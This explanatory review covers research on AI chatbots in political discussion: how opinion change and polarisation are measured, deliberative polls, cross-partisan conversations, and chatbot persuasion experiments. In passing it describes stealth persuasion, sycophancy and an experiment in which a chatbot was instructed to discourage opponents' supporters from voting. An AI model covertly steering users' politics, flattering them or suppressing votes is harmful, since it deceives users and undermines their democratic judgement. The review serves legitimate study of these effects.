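# AI in political discussion: what research shows about persuasion, deliberation and polarisation

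## What do opinion change, polarisation and deliberation mean, and how are they measured?

People now ask conversational artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, about parties and policies. Some campaigns reportedly use conversational AI to exchange text messages with voters, and researchers have tried using it to help people who disagree. Political scientists and psychologists study whether people change their minds after talking with an AI system, and whether political camps end up closer together or further apart. Much of the interest comes from a fear that whoever controls a popular chatbot could quietly shift the views of millions.

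When researchers recruit people to discuss politics with a chatbot built to persuade, their opinions change more than political advertising usually changes them (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). But when researchers hid such arguments in ordinary chatbot use, opinions barely changed (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). Understanding either result takes some vocabulary and a little arithmetic.

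### Attitudes and the distance between camps

An attitude is how strongly a person is for or against something. To measure a political attitude, researchers usually show people a statement, such as "the minimum wage should rise to $15 an hour", and ask how far they agree. Some use a scale from 0 to 100, and others offer five answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", numbered 1 to 5. Because a person's answer to a single question varies from one time to the next, researchers often average the answers to several related questions. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) averaged answers to three questions about college costs for undocumented immigrants. An attitude shift is a change in such a rating.

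Average opinion, though, is a poor measure of how divided people are. For example, four voters, two from each of two parties, might rate a higher minimum wage at 20, 40, 60 and 80.

| | Party A's voters | Party B's voters | Average of all four | Gap between parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 and 80 (mean 60) | 20 and 60 (mean 40) | 50 | 20 |
| The camps move apart | 50 and 90 (mean 70) | 10 and 50 (mean 30) | 50 | 40 |
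| Everyone moves up ten points | 50 and 90 (mean 70) | 30 and 70 (mean 50) | 60 | 20 |
| Two voters swap parties | 60 and 80 (mean 70) | 20 and 40 (mean 30) | 50 | 40 |

The gap in the last column is a simple measure of issue polarisation, the distance between people or parties in their views on policy. When the camps move apart, the gap doubles but the average stays at 50, so a survey that reported only the average would miss the change. When all four voters move up together, the average rises and the gap stays the same. The gap can also double without anyone changing their mind, if the voters at 40 and 60 swap parties, which political scientists call partisan sorting. Sorting matters a good deal for trends over decades, but hardly affects a half-hour experiment in which researchers record each person's party beforehand.

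Affective polarisation is how much more warmly people regard their own political side than the other. The standard measure is the "feeling thermometer" in the American National Election Study, a long-running US survey. Respondents rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and researchers subtract the rating of the opposing party from the rating of the respondent's own. In *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States*, Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues (2019) report that this difference grew from about 23 degrees in 1978 to about 41 in 2016. It grew because Americans cooled towards the opposing party, while their ratings of their own party did not rise. According to *Fear and Loathing in American Politics* (2024), a review essay, 8% of partisans gave the opposing party a zero in 2000, and 21% did in 2016.

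How much hatred such numbers reflect is debatable, and a sceptical essay from the Hoover Institution questions whether things are really that bad. Some other measures seem to pick up something besides dislike of opponents. By 2010, a third of Democrats and half of Republicans said they would be upset if their child married someone from the other party. Iyengar and colleagues note that this objection weakened sharply when researchers added that the future in-law rarely talked about politics, presumably because many respondents had been picturing someone zealous about it.

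The two kinds of polarisation can change independently. Iyengar and colleagues treat them as distinct and cite settings in which partisans grew more hostile while their policy disagreements shrank. A chatbot that brought two camps' views on immigration closer together might therefore leave them disliking each other just as much.

### Persuasion, deliberation and manipulation

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) defines persuasion as the process of altering someone's belief, position or opinion on a specific matter. *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion* (Druckman, 2022) also includes changes in behaviour, emotion and identity. The difference matters in practice because a person may come to agree that a charity deserves money and still give nothing.

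Deliberation is discussion in which people weigh reasons and information before they form or revise a view. Argyle (2025), in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, describes the democratic ideal behind it with an older phrase, the "unforced force of the better argument", and adds that the ideal depends on reliable information about many positions. Unlike persuasion, deliberation does not aim at a conclusion chosen in advance. People may weigh everything carefully and keep their original view, so the size of an attitude shift is a poor measure of how well they deliberated.

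In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) asked participants in divisive online chats how good the conversation had been and how willing they were to let political opponents express their views. An AI writing assistant improved both ratings but did not change participants' policy positions. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens before and after balanced briefing, small-group discussion and questions to experts.

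Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, instead of giving them reasons they can inspect. An attitude scale cannot detect it, because a true statistic and an invented one may change a person's rating by the same amount.

### What a chatbot is, and the parts it can play

Today's chatbots run on large language models, which are programs that developers train on enormous quantities of text. In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a passage. A model with only this training continues text fluently but is unreliable at answering questions or following instructions. Developers therefore add post-training. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) use this term for any later training that shapes how the model behaves. Developers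 might train the model on example conversations or reward replies that human raters prefer. Most post-training is meant to make the chatbot helpful, but it can also be used to make the chatbot better at changing minds.

A prompt is the text to which the model responds. It includes the user's question and usually a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the company or researcher running the chatbot, which the user normally does not see. Changing these instructions requires no new training, and a sentence or two can make a general assistant argue for a position. Hackenburg and colleagues' plainest version was "Be as persuasive as you can". Chen and colleagues wrote a much longer one, instructing the model to keep to an eighth-grade reading level, acknowledge emotions and anticipate counter-arguments.

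Depending on its instructions, the same model can play very different parts in a political discussion.

An AI acting as an open persuader argues for a position in a conversation that is plainly about that topic. In a sample exchange from Chen and colleagues, the chatbot introduces itself as an AI, names the topic (cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants) and asks what the participant thinks. The participant objects that people who followed the law should come first. The chatbot calls respect for legal channels admirable, then explains that many of these students have no legal route.

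Most people know chatbots as everyday advisers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that hundreds of millions of people talk with general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. An adviser has no assigned side, but it can still influence users through the facts it selects, or reinforce what they already believe through sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. An operator can also instruct the chatbot to include political arguments in ordinary help without disclosing the aim. This is stealth persuasion, and to the user it may look just like advice.

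An AI mediator works between people without arguing for either side. It might draft a statement that most members of a divided group could accept. A writing aid helps one speaker at a time. The assistant that Argyle and colleagues built, for example, suggested messages that its user could send, edit or ignore. A disguised participant is an AI system that passes for a person in a forum or text exchange. Chen and colleagues tested a mild form of this by having one version of their chatbot present itself as human and another identify itself as an AI.

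### How an experiment isolates an effect

Suppose a survey found that people who discuss politics with chatbots hold more left-wing views than people who do not. The chatbots may have changed their views, or younger people may both lean left and use chatbots more. A randomised experiment avoids this problem by choosing at random who has the persuasive conversation. With enough participants, the groups are alike on average in age, party and interest in politics, as well as in everything that was not measured. If their answers then differ by more than chance would produce, the conversation is the likely cause.

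In a common design, participants rate a statement, have a chat, and rate the statement again. Ratings can change for reasons other than persuasion, such as the first question making people think, so researchers compare the change with that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. If ratings rise from 50 to 57 in the persuasion group and from 50 to 52 in the control group, the effect is 5 points.

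Ideally, the control group also talks with an AI, but about an unrelated topic. Ten minutes of typing to a machine may bore people, amuse them or lead some to quit, and a comparison with people who did nothing would mix these effects with the effect of what the AI said. Velez and colleagues had their control participants chat about impressions of autumn.

The meaning of a measured effect also depends on the comparison used. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, assigned people to a chatbot arguing for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The two groups differed by about 3 percentage points in stated intention to vote for Harris, a gap that combines the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposing candidates. The people who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved about 2 points from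 their own earlier answers.

Most research on AI persuasion consists of survey experiments, in which researchers recruit participants, randomly assign them a message or conversation, and question them before it, after it or both. A field experiment also uses random assignment, but takes place under ordinary or near-ordinary conditions.

Even with random assignment, participants may guess a study's purpose and report the change they think the researchers want, which is one reason to question them again weeks or months later. Asking people how persuasive a message felt is also no substitute for measuring their attitudes. Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI's risk assessment of its o1 model for relying mainly on raters' impressions, because these rarely reflect how far a message moves opinion.

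Every estimate is also uncertain, and researchers usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval. If a study estimates an effect of 4 points with an interval from 1 to 7, its data are compatible with a small or a considerable effect, but hard to reconcile with no effect.

### Points, standard deviations and votes

Studies that use a 0 to 100 scale generally report effects in percentage points, meaning points on that scale. To compare these effects with those from studies that use other scales, researchers divide them by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. If the SD is 30 points, a shift of 6 points is an effect of 0.2 SD. If people mostly agree and the SD is only 15 points, the same shift is an effect of 0.4 SD, so a larger effect in SDs does not always mean that people moved further.

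Neither unit measures how many votes change. If 100 people each rate a proposal exactly 4 points higher, only those who started just below the midpoint switch from opposing it to supporting it, and there could be two of them or fifteen. A person who moves from 20 to 24 still opposes the proposal, and one who moves from 80 to 84 already supported it. The average would also rise by 4 points if ten people moved 40 points each and the other ninety stayed the same. A 4-point shift on a 100-point scale could therefore mean almost no new votes, or many more than 4 in every 100.

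The same opinion change can look larger or smaller depending on the unit used to report it. In an experiment by Velez and colleagues, an openly persuasive chat about a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, shifted attitudes by 0.36 SD, or 0.49 points on a five-point scale. Since a five-point scale has four steps from end to end, that is roughly 12 points on a scale of 0 to 100. The researchers also treated one of their questions, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as a ballot, counting support as a yes and a neutral or opposed answer as a no. By that count, the chat shifted the vote by 21 percentage points.

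*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also sorts five-point answers into support and everything else. Results reported this way can look large next to an average shift on a 0 to 100 scale, even when opinions changed by a similar amount.

A hypothetical vote differs from a real election, where people also hear the other side and some stay at home. Lin and colleagues therefore asked participants separately which candidate they preferred on a 0 to 100 scale, how likely they were to vote, and whom they would choose if the election were that day. A change in preference may not change the vote, since a voter can rate a candidate five points higher than before and still choose the opponent.

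### Exposure and acceptance

All these figures describe the effect of a conversation once it takes place, but outside a study somebody has to start it. In their 2025 framework, Chen and colleagues borrow the political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it. Persuasion needs both, and its effect on a whole population is roughly the share of people exposed multiplied by the average effect on them. A chatbot that moves its users by 10 points but reaches 2% of voters shifts average opinion by 0.2 points, while an advertisement that moves viewers by half a point but reaches 80% of voters shifts it by 0.4.

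In a survey experiment, nearly everyone assigned to a persuasive chatbot sees its message, because the conversation is part of the paid task. In a field experiment, many of those assigned may never see it. Researchers then usually report the average effect on everyone assigned, called the intention-to-treat effect, and separately estimate the effect on those who received the message. If the average effect is 1 point and the assignment led half the group to see the message, the effect on that half is about 2 points, provided that the assignment had no effect on the others.

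Multiplying exposure by acceptance treats the two as independent, which they probably are not. Velez and colleagues observe that people who raise politics with a chatbot unprompted are likely to be the most politically engaged, and their views tend to be the hardest to change. A company that wanted its chatbot to persuade more could have it bring up politics more often or argue harder, but users would then be more likely to notice and might leave. Reach may well be the bigger constraint, because, as Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) point out, the number of people who see a message varies far more across digital content in general than how much it persuades each of them.

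## What did discussion and campaigning do to opinions before chatbots?

Long before chatbots, researchers ran experiments on how people's political opinions change when they talk with each other, use social media or hear from a campaign. Discussion moved opinions further apart in some settings and closer together in others. Campaign messages mostly had very little effect, which is one reason the results with chatbots have attracted so much attention.

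### Why like-minded groups become more extreme

When people who lean the same way on a question discuss it together, the group and its members usually move towards a more extreme version of that view. This is called group polarisation. In *The Law of Group Polarization*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1999) gives the example of people who tend to support gun control and who, after discussing it together, support it with considerable enthusiasm. If two groups lean opposite ways, discussion within each group will also move them further apart.

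The finding goes back to the early 1960s, when James Stoner, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave management students twelve dilemmas about risk, such as whether someone with a secure job for life should join a new company with an uncertain future. The students answered alone, then agreed on answers in groups, then answered alone again. Twelve of the thirteen groups chose more risk than their typical member had chosen beforehand. When the students answered alone again, 39% had moved towards risk and 16% towards caution. Other researchers then found dilemmas that reliably made groups more cautious, such as whether to board a plane despite severe abdominal pain. The direction of the shift depended on where the members started, and groups that began nearer an extreme moved further.

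One of the two causes Sunstein describes is the supply of arguments. Suppose six people lean towards stricter gun laws, and each can think of two or three reasons for them and perhaps one against, with some differences between their lists. After an hour's talk, everyone may know a dozen reasons in favour and only a couple against. Supporting stricter laws more firmly is a sensible response to what they heard, even though the selection of arguments was lopsided.

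The other cause is social comparison. A woman who thinks of herself as a committed feminist may discover that others in the room are more committed than she is, and adjust her position so that she can keep seeing herself that way. In the risk experiments, learning what the others thought, without any discussion, produced a shift about half as large as discussion did. Sunstein points out that this doesn't prove social comparison caused the shift, because other people's opinions are also evidence about what is right.

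For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) had 63 Colorado citizens discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. People from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and people from conservative Colorado Springs talked in separate groups. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives became more conservative. The sample was small, but earlier experiments in several countries had shown the same pattern.

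In one experiment that Sunstein describes, mixed groups, with three people from each side of a question, moved towards the middle. They moved most on obscure facts, such as the US population in 1900, and least on public controversies such as capital punishment, probably because everyone had already heard the arguments. Anonymity can increase polarisation, but only when people are also reminded that they belong to the same group. Students who debated by computer from separate rooms polarised most when researchers had stressed their shared membership, and least when researchers had not.

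### A weekend in Dallas

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll, which works against both of the causes Sunstein gave for polarisation. Organisers supply arguments from each side, and participants never have to announce a verdict in front of the others. Sunstein noted in 1999 that Fishkin's groups did not systematically polarise, and attributed this to the unusual setting.

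*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes a large example called America in One Room. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited a random sample of registered US voters. Before seeing any material, the voters rated 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). They then received a briefing that set out the strongest arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee with varied politics had checked the briefing for balance.

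In September 2019, 526 of these voters spent a long weekend in Dallas. The organisers randomly divided them into groups of about 13, each with a moderator who tried to cover the arguments on both sides without revealing a personal view. The groups agreed on questions for panels of opposing experts and could send factual queries to neutral fact-checkers. They took no votes and did not have to reach agreement. Before leaving, 523 participants confidentially answered the original questionnaire again. A control group of 844 people who did not attend answered the same questions over the same period.

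Fishkin and colleagues concentrated on the 26 proposals that divided the parties most sharply. To qualify, a proposal needed at least 15% of each party at opposite ends of the scale, with most other party members leaning the same way as their own extremes. On 22 of the 26, the average Democrat and the average Republican ended the weekend closer together, while the control group hardly changed. The parties reached that result by quite different routes, as four of the proposals show. (The gaps are calculated before rounding.)

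| Proposal | Democrats' average | Republicans' average | Gap between parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.1 → 4.7 | 3.8 → 2.3 |
| Government savings bond for every newborn | 6.8 → 3.5 | 2.7 → 1.4 | 4.1 → 2.2 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.2 → 8.6 | 4.2 → 6.2 | 2.9 → 2.4 |
| Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.9 | 3.5 → 3.0 | 4.6 → 5.0 |

On refugees, Republicans moved most of the way towards the Democrats' position, while Democrats moved further in the direction they already favoured. Democratic support for the savings bond fell from 62% to 21%, and Republicans liked it even less than before. Republican support for the trade agreement rose from 23% to 62%. On the Green New Deal, a programme of investment in infrastructure and renewable energy, the gap between the parties widened slightly, but this could easily be chance. Deliberation also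 had less effect where the parties disagreed less to begin with. They moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 milder proposals.

Some of this narrowing could be a statistical artefact. People who first answer 0 or 10 can only stay there or move towards the middle, so they will tend to look more moderate the second time whatever happens in between. Comparing participants with the control group accounts for this, because its extreme members had the same room to move. On all 26 proposals, participants who had started at 0 or 10 moderated significantly more than the control group did.

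Democrats and Republicans also disliked each other less. On the feeling thermometer, Democrats' rating of Republicans rose 13 degrees from 19, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose 14 degrees from 20. The control group's ratings did not change. Ratings rose most among people with the most extreme policy views.

Fishkin and colleagues explain the change in opinions with an older psychological distinction between reasoning to defend a position and reasoning to get the right answer. People do more of the latter when they expect to justify their views to others and think their judgement will count. For the change in feelings, they point to research showing that hostile groups warm to each other when they meet as equals and work on a shared task. In earlier deliberative polls that tested parts of the process separately, people who only received the information changed their opinions little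 or not at all. America in One Room combined all the parts, so its results can't show which of them caused the changes. That makes it hard to compare with a private talk with a chatbot, which has only some of those parts.

### Who comes, who moderates and what lasts

People willing to give up a long weekend to discuss policy with strangers may be unusually open to persuasion. Inviting people at random does not solve this problem if only some accept. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) therefore compared the answers that participants and the control group gave before the event. They found no significant difference on five of seven questions about general political knowledge. The two groups were also about equally likely to say that people who strongly disagreed with them had good reasons, and felt about equally cold towards the opposing party.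 These checks make a big difference in outlook unlikely, but the groups may still have differed in something nobody measured, such as how much they enjoyed arguing.

A moderator, or whoever writes the briefing, could also steer people without their noticing. More than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group, and members of both parties disagreed equally strongly. This suggests that moderators didn't steer people openly, but participants could have missed subtler attempts. The direction of the opinion changes is perhaps better evidence against steering. Opinions moved left on average in four of the five policy areas but right on the economy, where one of the largest shifts occurred.

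Ten months later, opinions on policy had mostly gone back towards where they started, and the remaining change was no longer clearly different from the control group's. Fishkin and colleagues do not regard this as a failure of the poll as a form of public consultation, because its purpose is to learn what people think while the arguments are fresh in their minds. The reversal is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes deliberation will leave a country less divided.

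Surprisingly, voting intentions did differ. In October 2020, a year after Dallas, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by about 28 percentage points among the participants and by about 4 in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues checked whether different kinds of people had dropped out of the two groups and found no sign of it. They argue that the weekend made participants more politically engaged. Participants followed the campaign more closely than the control group, were more likely to think their own opinions worth hearing, and had learned more about which party controlled Congress. That is a plausible explanation for turnout, but a less convincing one for why they favoured Biden by such a margin once their policy views had drifted back. I would want to see the result repeated at another election before relying on it.

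Flying 500 people to a hotel for discussions is also expensive, and it doesn't change the opinions of voters who weren't there. Fishkin and colleagues suggest holding the discussions by video, with software moderating. Researchers have since tried AI mediators for related tasks.

### Short conversations between opponents

A much cheaper approach is to connect two political opponents online and let them talk on their own. In *Reducing political polarization in the United States with a mobile chat platform*, Combs, Tierney and colleagues (2023) built an app called DiscussIt and invited Democrats and Republicans to test it for money, without mentioning politics. The app paired each person with a supporter of the other party, gave both a pseudonym, and had them exchange messages about immigration or gun control over a week. A comparison group wrote an essay on the same questions. Several days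 later, to disguise the study's purpose, the researchers included the political questions in what looked like an unrelated health survey sent to everyone.

Among people who completed at least ten exchanges, polarisation fell by an estimated 0.22 SD on an index that combined policy views with feelings towards the parties. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 0.41, so the true effect could be large or close to zero. The change was statistically significant for policy views but not for feelings. Republicans seemed to move more than Democrats (0.38 SD against 0.09), although the difference could be due to chance. Participants whose partners used more civil language tended to depolarise more, but the researchers did not assign civility at random, and partners may have found it easier to be civil to people whose views were already softening.

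Lacko and Prošek (2025) later reran the analysis and reproduced the numbers, but were less sure how to interpret them. According to FORRT's record of the study, in an online catalogue of replications, they compared how well the data fit an effect with how well the data fit no effect. Only two of the results favoured an effect.

Santoro and Broockman (2022), in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, paired opposing partisans on video calls and asked them to describe their perfect day, which took about twelve minutes. Everyone in the first experiment spoke to an opponent, but the researchers told only some of them this. Those who knew rated the other party's voters 9 degrees warmer afterwards than those who did not. Three months later, the difference had disappeared.

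In a second experiment, Santoro and Broockman had some pairs discuss what they liked about their own party and others what they disliked about the opposing one. Neither topic made people significantly warmer toward the other party's supporters. This result may not apply to all political conversation, because the researchers chose party preference as a topic on which each pair was sure to disagree, while supporters of opposing parties often agree on particular policies. Even the perfect-day conversations did not make people more willing to abandon a candidate of their own party who violated democratic norms.

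In *Cross-partisan discussions reduced political polarization between UK voters*, de Jong (2024) matched 582 Labour and Conservative voters for ten-minute text chats about immigration or redistribution, without a moderator or advice on how to behave. Each could see the other's party and opinion during the chat. Sympathy for the other side rose, but by less when the two had started further apart on the issue. Opinions did not change significantly after the discussion. But Conservatives softened their stated views on immigration just before discussing it, which suggests that some apparent moderation is politeness.

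Both of these studies found warmer feelings and no clear change of opinion, while Combs and colleagues found something closer to the reverse. A week of messages gives people more time to absorb arguments than ten minutes does. But the effects are so uncertain that the contrast may not mean much.

Cooperating with political opponents may reduce hostility more than talking to them does. Woodley, DeFilippis and colleagues (2025), in *Defusing political animosity in the United States*, had opposing partisans play Tango, a cooperative online quiz that pairs anonymous partners and starts with harmless questions before moving to divisive ones. According to Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Can a Game Help Heal Division?*, one session made players warmer towards the other side, and some effects lasted up to four months, much longer than those of Santoro and Broockman's calls.

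### Changing what people scroll past

People see much of the opposing politics they encounter online without discussing it with anyone. In *Exposure to Opposing Views on Social Media Can Increase Political Polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) paid Democratic and Republican Twitter users to spend a month following an automated account that reposted messages from politicians, commentators and organisations on the other side. Republicans who followed the liberal account became substantially more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative one became slightly more liberal, though not by a statistically significant amount. Christopher Bail, who led this study, also worked on DiscussIt. The two results are compatible, since reading posts from the other side's politicians for a month is very different from exchanging messages with one of its voters for a week.

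Before the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to change what tens of thousands of consenting users saw. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues switched some of these users for three months from the usual ranked feed to one that showed the newest posts first. Those users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content, but their issue and affective polarisation did not measurably change. In *Like-minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues cut the content users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third and also found no measurable effect on polarisation.

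Feeds may still matter despite these results. Three months is short compared with a decade of use, and the experiments changed some people's feeds while their friends' stayed the same. Meta had also taken emergency measures around the election to limit inflammatory posts, so the unaltered feeds may have been less inflammatory than usual.

Researchers later found a way to run such experiments without a platform's help, using a browser extension that reordered people's feeds on X, formerly Twitter (Scientific American, *Algorithms really do create political polarization*). In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a language model to identify posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms. For ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, they moved these posts down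 the feed for some users and up for others. Ratings of the opposing party rose by about 2 degrees when the posts were moved down and fell by about 2 degrees when they were moved up. These changes were small but quick. The Facebook experiments may have found nothing because they altered the order or sources of posts in general, rather than moving a particular kind of post.

### Adverts, doorsteps and deep canvassing

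The best evidence on whether campaigns change people's votes comes from *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), in which Kalla and Broockman combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. Most tested contact such as letters, phone calls and visits to voters' homes. Kalla and Broockman's best estimate of the average effect on whom people vote for in a US general election was zero.

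They found two kinds of exception. A campaign could sometimes persuade people when the opposing candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign had spent heavily on identifying voters who might be open to its message. Contact long before election day also had an effect when researchers measured it straight away, but the effect faded before the vote. Even when campaigning doesn't change opinions, it can help a candidate win by getting existing supporters to turn out.

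Television advertising has a slightly larger effect, at least when people watch the advert as part of a survey. *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 survey experiments run during the 2016 presidential campaign, with 34,000 people and 49 adverts. On average, an advert changed how favourably people viewed a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, or a little over 1 point on a scale of 0 to 100. The effect on vote choice was too small to distinguish from zero. The effects varied little with whether an advert attacked or promoted a candidate, who paid for it, or which party the viewer supported.

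Velez and colleagues' openly persuasive chatbot moved opinion on a basic income roughly ten times as far as the adverts did, on a scale of the same length. But the comparison favours the chatbot. Nearly all Americans must already have had opinions about Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump by the autumn of 2016, while many people have never thought much about a basic income. A conversation also takes several minutes of effort, while an advert lasts perhaps thirty seconds.

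Deep canvassing is the exception among older methods. Canvassers ask what the voter thinks and listen without judging, rather than reciting a case. They also invite the voter to talk about a relevant experience, often after offering one of their own. In *Durably Reducing Transphobia*, Broockman and Kalla (2016) sent canvassers to voters' homes in Miami for conversations of about ten minutes. Compared with a control group who talked about recycling, these voters became roughly 10 degrees warmer towards transgender people on a feeling thermometer, and the effect was still there three months later.

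In a later study of attitudes to unauthorised immigrants, *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), Kalla and Broockman tried to find out what makes the method work. Attitudes didn't change when canvassers used arguments alone, but improved for at least four months when they also exchanged personal stories with people. The improvement was only 0.08 SD, which would be about 2 points on a 100-point scale if the SD were 30. Even that is expensive, because a campaign has to train canvassers and find people who will open the door and talk.

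### Why opinions resist change

The simplest reason campaigns persuade few people in general elections is that most voters have usually heard the message before. They also know each candidate's party, and most of them decide on that basis. Campaigns have had more success in primaries, where all the candidates belong to one party, and in referendums, where the ballot paper carries no party labels. Opposing campaigns also tend to answer each other, so a message that works in isolation may have no effect once the other side replies.

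Fishkin and colleagues explain that psychologists have found partisans look for flaws in arguments they dislike and accept those that suit them without much scrutiny. Some earlier studies reported that corrections could even backfire, leaving people more attached to the original error. This seems to be rare. Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and found no backfire. People generally seem to move slightly towards a good argument or an accurate fact, even when it is unwelcome.

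Getting people to pay attention is harder. One vote in millions will almost never decide an election, so an individual has little to gain from studying trade policy. Political scientists have long called this rational ignorance. Deliberative polls get around it by giving each person a real part in a small group, and survey experiments do so by paying participants, but campaigns can seldom do either.

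People who change their minds go home to the same friends, news sources and party loyalties as before. Santoro and Broockman expected their effects to fade partly for this reason, and the changes from America in One Room largely faded too. The more people hear about an issue from these sources, the harder their opinion is to change. Most Democrats at the Dallas event had probably heard about climate change for years but very little about savings bonds for newborns. Over the weekend, their average support for the Paris climate agreement changed by about 0.1 points out of 10, while their support for the bonds changed by more than 3.

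## How far does one conversation with a chatbot move a political view?

In experiments, a few minutes of conversation with a chatbot shifts people's preference between two famous presidential candidates by a few points out of 100. The shift can be more than 10 points on a policy that most people have rarely thought about. This is much the same pattern as in the weekend in Dallas.

### From single messages to conversations

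In the earliest experiments on AI persuasion, participants read a single message written by a language model, with no conversation, and then answered questions. Much of this work asked how favourably people viewed the messages, but people can admire a message without changing their minds. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured support for the policies themselves and found that the messages could change it.

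In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) compared a generic AI-written message with tailored messages and with interactive exchanges on controversial US issues. Neither tailored messages nor interactive exchanges were clearly more persuasive than the generic message.

An experiment on conspiracy theories drew attention to conversation as a way to change beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why they believed it. GPT-4 then argued against it, responding to the reasons they gave. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later, although many psychologists had thought such beliefs largely immune to evidence. Evidence can disprove a factual claim such as a conspiracy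 theory, but it can't settle in the same way which candidate someone should prefer, so the same researchers and several colleagues went on to test conversations about elections.

### Three elections and a ballot measure

Before the 2024 presidential election, Lin and colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans through two online survey platforms. Participants rated their preference from 0 (strongly Harris) to 100 (strongly Trump) and said how likely they were to vote. A random half picked the policy issue that mattered most to them, and the other half picked a personal quality such as integrity or charisma. Everyone then wrote about why their choice mattered and how the candidates differed on it.

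The researchers' software put these answers into the chatbot's instructions so that its first message could address the participant's concerns. The researchers instructed it to argue for one candidate in a positive, respectful and fact-based way, and to begin by acknowledging the participant's views. It could also search the web. The conversation had three rounds and took six to eight minutes. Participants wrote an average of about 32 words in the first round and slightly fewer after that.

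The researchers also instructed the chatbot to try to make its own candidate's supporters more likely to vote and the other candidate's supporters less likely. To discourage the other candidate's supporters, the instructions suggested arguing that one vote would make no difference, or that abstaining could be a form of protest. Afterwards, the researchers told participants that they had instructed the chatbot to persuade them, and reminded them that voting is an important right and responsibility.

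Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 before the Canadian federal election, with chatbots arguing for Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre, and before the Polish presidential election, with chatbots arguing for Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki. This time every participant discussed a policy issue, and the chatbots did not try to discourage anyone from voting.

They also ran an experiment in Massachusetts, where voters were about to decide on a measure to legalise and regulate psychedelic drugs. People with moderate views talked to a chatbot that argued either for or against the measure. Strong supporters and strong opponents talked to either a chatbot that argued against their position or a control chatbot that tried to persuade them that cats are better than dogs.

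| Experiment | Participants | Groups compared | Difference on a 0–100 scale (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential election | 2,306 | Pro-Harris and pro-Trump chatbots | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) |
| Canadian election | 766 | Pro-Carney and pro-Poilievre chatbots | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) |
| Polish election | 523 | Pro-Trzaskowski and pro-Nawrocki chatbots | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) |
| Psychedelics, moderates | 193 | Chatbots for yes and for no | 22.7 (17.0 to 28.5) |
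| Psychedelics, strong opponents | 99 | Chatbot for yes and control | 14.8 (6.0 to 23.7) |
| Psychedelics, strong supporters | 209 | Chatbot for no and control | 5.6 (2.3 to 8.9) |

(The Canadian and Polish rows leave out participants whose chatbots had restricted instructions, such as a ban on using facts.)

The first four rows combine the effects of two opposing chatbots, while the last two compare a persuasive chatbot with a neutral one. The largest shift in the table from a single persuasive chatbot is 14.8 points, among strong opponents of psychedelics. That estimate is based on only 99 people, so the true figure could be less than half as large. Strong supporters seem to have moved less, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons they made.

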